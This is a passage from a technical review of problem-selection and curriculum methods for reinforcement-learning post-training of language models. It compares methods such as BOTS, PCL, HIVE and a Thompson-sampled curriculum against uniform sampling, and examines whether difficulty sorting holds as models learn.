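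BOTS stores its estimate of each problem's pass rate as a Beta distribution. For a problem in the batch, it adds the real successes and failures at full weight. For every other problem, it adds imaginary rollouts, split into successes and failures according to the predicted pass rate and scaled by a weight ρ, which is 0.1 by default. With groups of sixteen, each such problem gets 1.6 imaginary rollouts per step. Each step also erases 10% of the accumulated evidence, so the imaginary rollouts for an untried problem level off at sixteen, the weight of one real group.

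Shen and colleagues varied ρ with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using three random starts. With direct evidence alone, the method's early choices were almost indistinguishable from random ones, which supports the argument about sparse visits. Using inferred evidence for untried problems helped immediately, but at high values of ρ the method later picked more and more problems that the policy always solved. Values from 0.05 to 0.2 worked best.

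The next table compares BOTS with two simplified versions, one that uses only direct evidence, as MoPPS does, and one that relies almost entirely on inferred evidence. It gives the number of steps each needed to match the best result of random sampling, relative to random sampling's own number:

| Model and subject | Direct only | Inferred only | Both (BOTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
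| 1.5B, code | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B, logic | never | never | 1.05 |
| 7B, maths | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 7B, code | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| 7B, logic | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best in four of the six settings. Inferred evidence alone was nearly as good on maths and code with the smaller model, and better on both with the larger one, but it did much worse on logic. The benefit of BOTS over random sampling was mostly speed, and its best result by the end of training was higher by at most a relative 5%.

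Measuring the reference scores can take a lot of compute if nobody has done it already. GURU, the collection used here, includes them for two models. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) instead trains a small model to predict each problem's pass rate. For rewards with partial credit, the model predicts their variance.

### Predicting from the text

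Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), introduced by Gao, Kim and colleagues in 2025, trains a value model to estimate a problem's pass rate from its text. This takes one forward pass and no generated answer. According to Gu and colleagues, PCL favours problems with predicted pass rates near 50%. Each group of rollouts gives the value model another training example, so it learns alongside the policy and can estimate pass rates for problems the policy has never tried.

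Gao and colleagues first ran experiments on batch size and problem difficulty. Larger batches give steadier gradients but take longer to generate, so they looked for the size that best balanced the two. They found that problems of intermediate difficulty worked best, and report that PCL identified such problems 12.1 times as fast as rollout-based filtering on MATH and 16.9 times as fast on DeepScaleR. These figures cover only the selection of problems. A whole run speeds up much less because the policy still has to generate rollouts and learn from them.

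Wu and colleagues measured whole runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives the average score on six maths tests and the total training time:

| Model | Dynamic sampling | GRESO | PCL | HIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4%, 94 h | 48.1%, 64 h | 46.2%, 65 h | 48.8%, 60 h |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9%, 84 h | 59.4%, 63 h | 53.6%, 64 h | 60.1%, 60 h |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.1%, 176 h | 33.9%, 90 h | 31.0%, 91 h | 34.4%, 80 h |
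| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.1%, 102 h | 54.2%, 63 h | 50.7%, 64 h | 54.7%, 60 h |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8%, 198 h | 58.6%, 112 h | 52.0%, 114 h | 59.7%, 86 h |

PCL took 25% to 48% less time than dynamic sampling but scored lower with every model. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who had to adapt PCL from a fixed time limit to a fixed number of steps. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama, the whole deficit comes from one test, AMC.

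### Checking a prediction before generating rollouts

HIVE combines a problem's history with a check by the current policy. It first narrows the pool using the score for zero-variance groups and the policy's uncertainty while generating its most recent answers to each problem. It then runs the remaining problems through the current policy and measures the policy's uncertainty about each next token of the problem text. Answers are generated for the half with the higher average uncertainty.

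This check measures uncertainty about a problem's wording, not its solution. Wu and colleagues' proof that it ranks problems correctly assumes that uncertainty about the text closely tracks uncertainty about the answers. Their experiments suggest that the check is informative anyway. When they replaced it with problem length, the share of rare tokens, the density of mathematical symbols or a formatting score, the smallest Qwen model's average fell from 48.8% to between 43.6% and 45.1%, with similar numbers of rollouts.

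GRESO already achieves most of HIVE's saving over dynamic sampling. Compared with GRESO, HIVE cut training time by a further 5% to 11% with four of the models and 24% with the 7-billion-parameter model. HIVE's lead in accuracy with that model is doubtful. It depends on a MATH500 score of 93.0%, compared with 82.9% for dynamic sampling, but when Wu and colleagues trained the same model on a different pool of problems, HIVE scored 82.6% and dynamic sampling scored 82.8%.

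The text check can also judge problems with no history, so it may be useful for large pools. But removing the history stage worsened the trade-off between accuracy and the number of rollouts, because too many unhelpful candidates then reached the text check.

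## Do curricula beat random order in controlled comparisons?

Choosing which problems to train on can beat uniform sampling, but in careful comparisons the gain is only one or two percentage points, and in some setups it disappears. Ordering the same problems from easy to hard usually works no better than a random order, and in one test it worked worse. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how they set the learning rate, divided up each batch and measured compute.

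### One curriculum in ten batch shapes

Koyluoglu tested a bandit method called the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC). Before training, the model tries every problem eight times, and TSC sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers. For each place in the batch, TSC uses Thompson sampling to choose a bin with a high reward spread, then picks a random problem from it. SPaCe also uses Thompson sampling to choose among clusters, but it looks for a low solve rate and doesn't make a fresh choice for each place. After the rollouts, TSC updates its estimate of the bin's spread with the same Kalman rule as KGPS, but it fixes the noise R at 0.0356. A new bin starts with an estimate of 0.30 and a variance of 0.01, so a group with three correct answers out of eight, which has a spread of 0.48, moves the estimate to 0.34. The variance of every unused bin grows slightly at each step,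 so TSC eventually tries neglected bins again.

This rule mostly picks problems of medium difficulty. In runs of 500 steps, 89% of the draws came from the bins in which the untrained model had succeeded on three, four or five of its eight tries. Those bins hold 18% of the pool. As the model improved, the draws shifted from the five-of-eight bin towards the three-of-eight bin.

To compare TSC with uniform sampling, Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B on the DeepScaleR pool for 250 steps per run. The runs covered ten batch shapes, each a different combination of problems per step and rollouts per problem. For each method and shape, Koyluoglu tried at least three learning rates, adding more until the rates tested just above and below the best one both did worse. Each setting was run with two random seeds, for a total of 168 runs. All runs trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights,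 and left the original model unchanged. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 answers to each of 500 held-out problems. The untrained model scores 37.54%.

| Problems × rollouts | Uniform | TSC | Difference | Zero-variance groups removed | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 | 55% | 0.97 |
| 8 × 4 | 39.84% | 40.77% | +0.93 | 57% | 1.24 |
| 4 × 8 | 40.70% | 40.49% | −0.21 | 83% | 1.08 |
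| 16 × 4 | 40.48% | 41.12% | +0.64 | 55% | 1.32 |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% | +2.01 | 77% | 1.40 |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% | −0.33 | 88% | 1.08 |
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | +2.07 | 57% | 1.51 |
| 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% | +0.87 | 80% | 1.36 |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% | +0.80 | 85% | 1.46 |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | +0.94 | 96% | 1.18 |

(The last column measures how varied the difficulty of the problems within one TSC step is.)

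TSC's best score was 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for uniform sampling. Training added about a third more with TSC (5.4 points) than with uniform sampling (4.1 points). TSC was ahead in seven shapes and behind in three, and those three all had four problems per step.

Most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The standard deviation of a single run is about 0.8 points, so a difference between two averages of two runs must exceed about 1.6 points to be distinguishable from noise. Only the differences for the 8 × 8 and 32 × 4 shapes are that large. The average difference over all ten shapes, 0.64 points, is more reliable and is 2.5 standard errors above zero.

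The two methods also work best with different shapes. Uniform sampling does well with few problems and many rollouts, because more rollouts are its only way to get mixed rewards from very easy or very hard problems. TSC already picks problems that tend to give mixed rewards, so it can use its rollouts on more problems instead. A fairer comparison lets each method use its best shape for a given number of rollouts:

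| Rollouts per step | Best uniform score | Best TSC score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 |
| 32 | 40.70% | 40.77% | +0.07 |
| 64 | 41.64% | 42.25% | +0.61 |
| 128 | 41.59% | 42.94% | +1.35 |

By this measure, TSC is useful mainly for developers who can run large batches and want the highest accuracy. For a modest target, uniform sampling needs fewer rollouts. It reached 40.5% with 4,000 in total, while TSC needed 8,000. When Koyluoglu extended the 8 × 8 and 32 × 4 runs to 1,000 steps, TSC stayed ahead by 1.3 and 1.1 points on average over the later checkpoints.

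### Is the bandit needed?

Koyluoglu also tried two fixed rules in place of the bandit, both in the 8 × 8 shape. One removed every problem that the untrained model had solved zero or eight times and sampled uniformly from the rest. The other kept the nine bins but gave them fixed weights, with none on the two end bins and more on the harder bins among the rest.

| Method | Accuracy | Zero-variance groups used in training | Rollouts per step |
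|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.24% | 46% | 64 |
| Fixed filter | 41.22% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights | 41.57% | 19% | 64 |
| TSC | 42.25% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.51% | 0% | 137 |

The fixed rules achieved half and two thirds of TSC's gain. TSC led them by 1.0 and 0.7 points, which is within the noise, so updating the mix during such a short run may not improve on a sensible fixed choice.

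The gains over uniform sampling in this table also depend on the shape. Uniform sampling did unusually badly at 8 × 8, scoring lower than it did at 4 × 8 with half as many rollouts. With the same 64 rollouts per step arranged as 4 × 16, it scored 41.64%, level with the fixed weights at 8 × 8. The fixed rules might also improve in another shape, but Koyluoglu tested them only at 8 × 8.

DAPO matched TSC's accuracy but generated 34,280 rollouts over the run, 2.1 times TSC's 16,000, and took 7.8 hours instead of less than five. These figures exclude the 303,760 rollouts that TSC needs to sort the pool. DAPO needs no sorting, so although TSC generates about 18,000 fewer rollouts per run, its total is lower only from about the seventeenth run on the same pool.

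Koyluoglu also compared TSC with SPaCe's selection rule, using 21 clusters based on topic and difficulty. TSC scored 41.0% and SPaCe 40.7%, although 54% of SPaCe's groups had zero variance, compared with 23% of TSC's.

### What predicts the gain?

The SPaCe result fits poorly with the usual argument that a curriculum helps by removing zero-variance groups. The results from the ten batch shapes don't support that argument either, because the share of these groups that TSC removed had no correlation with its gain in accuracy (r ≈ 0, 95% interval −0.63 to +0.63). At 4 × 32, TSC removed 96% of them and gained 0.9 points, while at 32 × 4 it removed 57% and gained 2.1. The interval is wide because there are only ten shapes.

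The variety of difficulty within a step was a much better predictor. Koyluoglu measured it by entropy:

entropy = −Σ q · log₂ q

Here q is the share of a step's problems from each bin. A step split evenly between two bins has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split evenly between three has 1.58 bits. Across the ten shapes, the correlation between entropy and TSC's gain was 0.88. TSC's gain rose by about 5.1 points with each extra bit, and TSC was ahead in every shape above 1.14 bits and behind in every shape below.

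Koyluoglu tested whether variety caused the gain by raising it within one shape in two ways, and neither helped as much as the correlation predicts. The first changed the temperature that controls how evenly TSC chooses bins. At 8 × 8, this moved the entropy from 0.55 to 2.05 bits, but TSC's gain rose and fell between 0.5 and 2.0 points with no matching trend. The second kept each bin's average share the same but spread the bins more evenly over individual steps. At 4 × 4, this raised the entropy from 0.97 to 1.37 bits and added 0.9 points, compared with the 2.0 predicted, and TSC still trailed uniform sampling.

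Batch shape probably explains part of the correlation. A step with more problems can cover more bins, and uniform sampling tends to do worse with more problems per step, which makes TSC's gain look larger. Koyluoglu found that the number of problems per step adds nothing to the prediction once entropy is included, but ten data points are too few to separate the effects of these two related quantities with confidence.

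### More reliable answers, few new ones

In Koyluoglu's runs, the average score rose because the model more reliably solved problems it could already solve, rather than because it solved new ones. Averaged over the ten shapes, the model solved 15.1% of held-out problems in all 16 tries after training with TSC, compared with 14.2% after uniform sampling and 12.8% before training. It solved 75.0% at least once with TSC and 75.5% with uniform sampling, up from 73.4% before training.

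In each TSC run, the model learned to solve about 21 of the 500 problems every time, compared with 16 in each uniform run. The untrained model had already solved most of these problems in 12 to 15 of its 16 tries. Both methods also solved about 36 problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in all 16 tries. But two runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so most of those successes were luck.

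This fits the choice of problems TSC trained on. Only 0.3% of them came from the never-solved and always-solved bins. TSC's gain was largest on the middle third of the test problems by difficulty, at 1.0 points, compared with 0.6 on the hardest third and 0.3 on the easiest.

### Larger models and larger batches

On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, TSC was ahead in all three shapes that Koyluoglu tried, by 0.9, 1.4 and 2.9 points. On Qwen3-4B, TSC led by 0.7 points after 250 steps in a single pair of runs. The larger model solves more of the pool from the start, so it has less to gain from a better choice of problems.

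The 4B runs also include the only test with larger batches. With eight problems per step, TSC reached 57.6% after 500 steps and uniform sampling reached 55.7%. With 64 problems per step, both finished at 57.6%, even though TSC had cut the share of zero-variance groups from 54% to 14%. TSC with the small batch matched uniform sampling with the large one using an eighth of the rollouts. Each figure comes from one run. If the pattern holds, the accuracy gains at 1.7 billion parameters may not carry over to large training runs, which often use hundreds of problems per step.

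### Programming problems and graded reports

Koyluoglu repeated the comparison on Python problems from KodCode, rewarding only programs that passed all their unit tests. After 32,000 rollouts in the 8 × 8 shape, the 1.7B model solved 71.9% of held-out problems with TSC and 70.6% with uniform sampling, up from 66.1% before training. The improvement from training was about 28% larger with TSC, which matched uniform sampling's best score with 63% of the rollouts. In the 32 × 4 shape, TSC led by 0.8 points.

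The gain did not clearly carry over to other programming tests. TSC was ahead on HumanEval+ by 1.0 and 0.4 points in the two shapes but behind on MBPP+ by 1.5 and 0.6. Koyluoglu suggests TSC may fit the format of its training problems more closely. KodCode and HumanEval+ problems give the signature of the function to write, while MBPP+ problems give a sentence and one example. Differences between seeds were as large as these gaps, so chance is an equally good explanation.

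Graded rewards are a harder case for methods that select by reward spread. When the task was writing financial research reports, only 1.1% of groups had zero variance, so there was almost nothing to filter out. The spread also barely differed between questions. When Koyluoglu sorted the questions into five equal bins by average score, the average spread was 0.07 in the hardest bin and between 0.11 and 0.13 in the others.

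A simulation shows why partial credit can have this effect. If even poor answers meet 15% of the criteria, zero-variance groups almost vanish, but the spread of rewards also varies less between problems. This variation, relative to the average spread, falls from 0.67 to 0.13. It stays at 0.67 if poor answers earn nothing. A graded reward can therefore still guide selection when bad answers score close to zero. The share of unit tests a program passes would be one such reward, if wrong programs usually pass few tests.

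For the research agent, a model with 30 billion parameters, Koyluoglu changed TSC so that it re-sorted the questions as the model improved and gave extra weight to the middle bins. With similar reward spreads in most bins, these weights result in about half the draws coming from the middle bin. The experiment therefore mostly tested a preference for medium-difficulty questions and provides little evidence about whether reward spread is a useful guide for choosing questions.

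Training on each of the 352 questions once, with uniform sampling, raised the agent's score from 59.9% to 63.2%. With TSC, the agent reached 62.8% after 45% as many rollouts. Each method was run only once, and the 95% interval for the difference between these scores is −3.7 to +2.6 points, wider than the whole gain from training. The saving in rollouts also depends on stopping early, because further training with TSC did not raise the score.

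### Does the order matter by itself?

TSC changes which problems the model practises on, whereas an easy-to-hard schedule can keep the same problems and change only their order. Tests of order alone have been less favourable.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), models trained on synthetic puzzles whose difficulty is known exactly because a program builds them from a chosen number of steps or characters. Besides random order, there were four schedules. Two went through the difficulty levels one at a time, upwards or downwards. The other two started with the easiest or the hardest level and kept adding the next. All runs had the same number of updates, and the tests included levels harder than any in training. The table gives accuracy after GRPO on the hardest test levels of two kinds of arithmetic word problem:

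| Model | Problem type | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Chain of steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Chain of steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Chain of steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | One long sum | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | One long sum | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | One long sum | 51% | 59% | 58% |

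Training made a large difference, but the order of the problems made almost none. Mordig and colleagues found the same with the other schedules, on knights-and-knaves puzzles, and with supervised fine-tuning. The models' answers were also about the same length regardless of order.

A likely reason is that a random mixture already contains easy problems. When hard problems give no reward at first, the model can learn from the easy ones in the same batch, and the hard ones become useful later without a schedule. In Parashar's Blocksworld experiment, a model learned nothing from hard puzzles alone but did learn from an equal mixture, although the best gradual schedule did better. Mordig and colleagues fixed the number of updates and compared final accuracy, so a schedule could still have sped up learning along the way. They also tested only schedules set in advance, which can't respond to the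 model's progress.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* that order did matter, but that random mixing worked better. They trained a tiny 107-million-parameter model from scratch on generated stories about objects changing hands. In deductive tasks, the model works out who ends up with an object. In abductive tasks, it works out which event is missing from the story. Difficulty increases with the number of events to follow ("depth") or the number of distracting people and objects ("complexity").

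With the same budget of 220,000 tasks, uniform mixing beat a three-stage easy-to-hard schedule by 3.7 percentage points when the stages increased complexity and by 6.1 when they increased depth. Splitting the budget into six stages worked worse than splitting it into three. The easy-to-hard order gave better results on hard tasks and the reverse order gave better results on easy ones, but neither matched uniform mixing overall.

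Zhu and colleagues attribute this to recency. Later updates overwrite earlier ones, so the last have the strongest influence, and a model that finishes on one kind of task partly loses its skill at the others. Mixing in 20% of earlier material helped mainly on the easier tasks. By contrast, the smallest Llama model in Mordig and colleagues' experiment still solved 98% of the easiest problems after finishing on the hardest. Long chains of arithmetic use the same steps as short ones, so the model lost little. The two results are compatible if a staged schedule does harm only when later stages don't keep earlier skills in use, which Ding and Ye's measurements of transfer also suggest. The story experiment had only one training run per schedule and didn't test these schedules on a larger model.

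*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways of ranking maths problems, including the number of reasoning steps, the model's pass rate and its uncertainty. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on the same 20,000 problems in ascending, descending or random order. The study used supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO.

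No difficulty ranking or sort direction gave the best results in every comparison. Llama scored 70.9% on GSM8K when training began with the problems that needed the most steps, compared with 62.5% for random order and 60.4% for the opposite order. On MATH, Gemma did best with the fewest steps first, scoring 25.8%, compared with 21.7% for random order and 19.5% for most steps first.

Some of these differences are probably noise. On MATH, 17 of the 20 orderings beat random order with Gemma, while none did with Mistral. When sorting and reverse sorting both help one model and both hurt another, an unusually low or high random-order score explains the results more simply than a benefit from order does. Each test had 512 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The results were more consistent for problems that the model solved about half the time. Starting with them beat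 leaving them until last in 12 of 15 comparisons, although Jia and colleagues did not test whether this also holds in reinforcement learning.

### Moving past medium difficulty

Another possibility is to choose medium problems first and then harder ones, judged by the current model. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested this with GRPO on GSM8K, using a general model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the problem counted towards the update only if the number of correct answers fell in the current band. The staged curriculum moved through bands of 5–7, 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–3 correct answers, and went on to the next whenever progress on a separate set of problems stalled. Each score is an average over three seeds:

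| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Whole pool, fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Medium band only (3–5 correct) | 64.5% |
| Staged, at the end of the 2–4 band | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the 1–3 band | 64.1% |

The staged curriculum beat the medium band in every seed, by 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points. If anything, the comparison favored the other three methods, because Li and colleagues reported each one's best test score from any point in its run but chose the curriculum's checkpoints using the separate problems.

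Training only on problems in the medium band was no better than plain GRPO, despite producing a larger share of useful groups. The fixed order beat both, even though it never updated its difficulty scores and many problems changed difficulty during training. The staged curriculum beat the fixed order by an average of only 0.7 points, and most of that lead came from one seed.

The drop in the last band is weaker evidence that the problems had become too hard. In two of the three seeds, accuracy on the separate problems also fell by 9 to 12 points when training continued in the 2–4 band past the chosen checkpoint, so longer training alone may have caused some of the decline. No run trained in the 2–4 band from the start, so the experiment also can't separate the benefit of harder problems from that of the easier stages before them.

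### Why the reports disagree

The word "curriculum" covers both selecting problems and ordering them. TSC, DAPO and the narrow bands of Bae and colleagues leave problems out or use them less, while Mordig and colleagues kept nearly the same mix and changed the sequence. A positive result for selection is therefore compatible with a negative one for order. Many methods do both, and comparing them only with uniform sampling can't show which part helped.

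The learning rate can change a result by more than the curriculum does. In Koyluoglu's 4 × 4 shape, doubling the rate from its best value lowered uniform sampling's score from 41.0% to 36.9%, a bigger change than any gain from TSC. TSC's average lead was 0.3 points when both methods used a rate of 0.00001, and 1.3 points when both used 0.00002. At 8 × 8, the best rate for TSC was eight times the best rate for uniform sampling. A developer who tunes the rate for a new method and reuses it for the baseline will therefore tend to overstate the gain.

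Even when both methods are carefully tuned, the measured gain can depend on the size of the LoRA adapter. When Koyluoglu doubled the adapter size at 8 × 8 and tuned both methods again, uniform sampling stayed at 40.2% but TSC fell from 42.3% to 40.7%, so its lead shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5. Part of the original gain came from TSC tolerating a higher learning rate with the smaller adapter. None of these runs trained the whole model.

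Whether uniform sampling beats selection by difficulty can depend on how many problems each step covers. With 64 rollouts per step, uniform sampling is ahead by 0.3 points when the rollouts cover four problems and behind by 2.0 points when they cover eight. As far as Koyluoglu could tell, the published results for each earlier selection method covered only one number of problems per step and one learning rate. In the GSM8K experiment, one pass over the 7,473 problems took 7,473 steps, so each update used answers to a single problem and difficulty could not vary within a step.

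Studies also differ in whether they count the rollouts used to sort the pool and those that a filter discards. On the KodCode problems, TSC matched uniform sampling's best score with 9,600 fewer rollouts, but sorting the pool took 73,800. About eight runs would have to share the sorted pool to save as many rollouts as the sorting used.

Few of these studies have enough runs to measure a difference of one point. With the variation that Koyluoglu found, a study would need about five runs per method before a one-point difference exceeded the 95% noise range. Reporting the best checkpoint or the best of several settings makes the problem worse.

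Finally, most of the evidence comes from small models on tasks they have not yet mastered. None of the ordering experiments here used a model above 9 billion parameters. In studies that test two model sizes, the larger model sometimes gains less, as with TSC at 4 billion parameters and SEC at 7 billion. But the effects of model size and difficulty are hard to separate, because the same pool is easier for a larger model. A fair test at larger scale would need a pool as hard for the large model as DeepScaleR is for the small one.

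## Why is difficulty sorted in advance, and does the sorting hold?

Fixed schedules, AdaRFT and most bandits need problems sorted by difficulty before training starts. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) criticize this in an appendix to *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, a paper about models that write their own training problems. They argue that curriculum methods for language models "presuppose that difficulty can be meaningfully partitioned a priori" and reward the model's progress only indirectly.

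The objection applies to Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC). Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the training problems fall into distinct categories. They list this reliance on predefined categories as a limitation, and did not test SEC with less clearly defined categories or ones inferred by an algorithm.

DAPO and the online filter of Bae and colleagues generate rollouts first and then judge each problem by its own result, rather than sorting problems in advance. Sundaram and colleagues nevertheless group both with SEC as methods that divide problems into difficulty buckets. A pass-rate band of 30% to 70% can be called a bucket, but the problems in it depend on the current policy's answers at every step. Like SEC, both filters draw from a fixed pool of problems.

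The complaint about indirect rewards is fairer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SEC's reward is only a proxy for performance at the end of training. Measuring that performance would require a complete run for every choice, and testing the model often during training also takes a lot of compute. DAPO doesn't measure progress at all, and Actor-Curator counts only improvement on each problem itself.

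### Four assumptions

The objection to sorting in advance covers several assumptions, which can fail separately:

- **Difficulty is one number.** A single score ranks the problems correctly for whichever model is in training.
- **Problems in a bin behave alike.** The results on a few of them are a good guide to the rest.
- **The bins stay valid.** Problems that belong together before training still belong together later.
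- **The pool contains learnable problems.** At least some of them give the current policy mixed rewards.

The methods differ in which of these they need:

| Method | One number | Alike within bins | Bins stay valid | Learnable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filters and schedules | Yes, unless the scores come from the model in training | Yes | Yes, until the next scoring | Yes |
| AdaRFT | Yes | Yes, for problems with similar scores | Only the ranking | Yes |
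| Bandits over bins | Only if the bins are difficulty levels | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Per-problem prediction (GRESO, MoPPS, KGPS) | No | No | No bins, but old results must still be informative | Yes |
| Filtering after generation (DAPO, Bae's filter) | No | No | No | Yes |

Unlike AdaRFT, a bandit needs the problems to be grouped but not ordered. It keeps updating its estimate of each bin's value, so it can adjust when a whole bin becomes easier. It works less well when some of a bin's problems become easy and others stay hard.

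### Why developers sort anyway

One reason to sort problems by difficulty in advance is convenience. Chen and colleagues point out that many reasoning datasets are already divided into parts, such as maths, programming and planning, or the five difficulty levels of MATH.

Sorting also gives the bandit enough data to learn an estimate for each bin. A run of 250 steps with eight problems per step produces 2,000 groups of rollouts, an average of about 222 for each of the nine bins. If Koyluoglu had crossed the bins with the seven topics in DeepScaleR, each of the 63 combinations would have averaged about 32 groups. If the bandit had kept a separate estimate for each problem, most estimates would have had no data.

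Koyluoglu measured how much pooling the results helps, using a run of Qwen3-4B with uniform sampling. Reliability here is the share of the differences between estimates that reflects real differences in reward spread, with the rest due to chance:

| One estimate for each | Number of estimates | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Bin, by number of correct answers out of eight | 9 | 0.994 |
| Cluster, by topic and rough difficulty | 21 | 0.958 |
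| Problem, after one visit | 37,970 | 0.634 |
| Problem, after ten visits | 37,970 | 0.945 |

Visiting every problem ten times would take about 3 million rollouts, the same number as in 190 runs of that length. The nine bins give more reliable estimates from a single run, but each estimate describes an average problem in the bin, not any particular one.

### Is difficulty one number?

Educational testing has a precise version of this assumption. In the Rasch model, a student with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

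p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. Every student finds the same questions hardest, and a better student is more likely to answer any question correctly.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to published results from language models instead of students, using more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They sorted the questions by β and divided them into ten bins. When they tested Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest. When they fine-tuned models on one bin, the gains were largest on neighbouring bins and shrank with distance. A single scale can therefore describe difficulty reasonably well when it averages over thousands of models.

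That scale is only weakly related to most human ideas of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with β on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. School grade and expert ratings also predicted β poorly.

Labels based on reasoning steps did no better in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Annotators had marked the questions as easy, medium or hard, but accuracy fell in that order for only three of twelve models. Meaningless labels would produce that order for about two models in twelve. With only 64 hard questions, though, chance could have hidden a modest real difference.

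Difficulty also varies somewhat between models. On word puzzles with spelling constraints, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.457 between models' results, which was higher than any model's correlation with human results. For example, about 84% of human solvers found the word "illicit", which the models missed 98% of the time.

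Part of the disagreement arises because "difficulty" can mean several things. Jia and colleagues, for example, score how hard a problem is to understand separately from how many steps it takes to solve. One model might easily understand a long description but fail at the algebra, while another might be able to do the algebra but misunderstand the description.

A curriculum needs difficulty labels that suit the model being trained. DeepScaleR comes with labels measured with a stronger model. Koyluoglu compared them with the pass rates of Qwen3-1.7B and found a correlation of −0.64, which is negative because pass rates fall as difficulty rises. The correlation is fairly strong, but the labels identified only about a third of the problems on which the smaller model got the same result in all eight attempts. Such problems give GRPO nothing to learn from, and a filter based on the labels would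 leave most of them in the training set. The labels are still good enough for a rough easy-to-hard order.

### Do problems in the same bin behave alike?

Scoring each problem with the model being trained avoids the mismatch between models, but eight attempts give a noisy estimate of the pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 50% on a problem will get exactly four of eight attempts right only 27% of the time.

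When Koyluoglu remeasured 500 problems with sixteen attempts each, 34% of them moved to a different bin. But no bin's average reward spread changed by more than 0.025, and the ranking of the bins stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.95). A bandit over bins uses only these averages, so it can work well even though many individual labels are wrong. A filter that permanently deletes problems is more vulnerable to wrong labels, because each one can remove a useful problem.

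The nine bins account for 42% of the variation in reward spread between groups of rollouts, compared with 11% for the clusters based on topic and rough difficulty. According to the reliability figures, only about 63% of the variation reflects real differences between problems, so the bins account for roughly two thirds of the real variation.

We estimate that noise in the labels reduces the average absolute advantage by about 8% from its maximum. Koyluoglu calculates that drawing only from the four-of-eight bin gives an average of 0.80, or 2.15 times as much as uniform sampling. The same version of GRPO would give 0.87 on problems with a true pass rate of exactly 50%.

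It also lets in some zero-variance groups, in which all rewards are identical. If the labels were exact, at most 2.4% of the groups from the three middle bins would have zero variance. Koyluoglu's bandit, TSC, drew about nine-tenths of its problems from those bins, but 10.7% of its groups in the first 250 steps had zero variance. Some of these came from the other bins, but most of the excess probably came from problems whose true pass rates were closer to 0 or 1 than their labels.

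All of this concerns only how often the model succeeds. The coin-flip experiment of Yang and colleagues showed that a model can learn different things from problems with the same pass rate.

### Do the bins stay valid as the model learns?

As a model learns, the ranking of problems by difficulty can stay the same while the set of medium-difficulty problems changes. In the Rasch model, for example, raising a language model's ability by 1 raises its pass rate from 50% to 73% on one problem and from 25% to 48% on another. The first problem is still easier, but the second is now the one of medium difficulty.

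Li and colleagues observed something close to this. They followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run, with 32 attempts at each problem at every checkpoint. The average pass rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%. The final ranking still had a correlation of 0.81 with the initial one, but most of the medium problems had been replaced:

| Training step | Rank correlation with the start | Share of the initial medium band still in it |
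|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 58.5% |
| 500 | 0.85 | 29.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 27.0% |
| 7,473 | 0.81 | 20.7% |

The medium band covered pass rates from 37.5% to 62.5%. It held 270 problems at the start and 160 at the end, and only 56 were in it both times.

Some of this turnover is measurement noise, which alone can move a problem near the edge of a band across it. After 100 steps the model had trained on at most 100 of the 7,473 training problems, but over 40% of the problems in the band had already left it.

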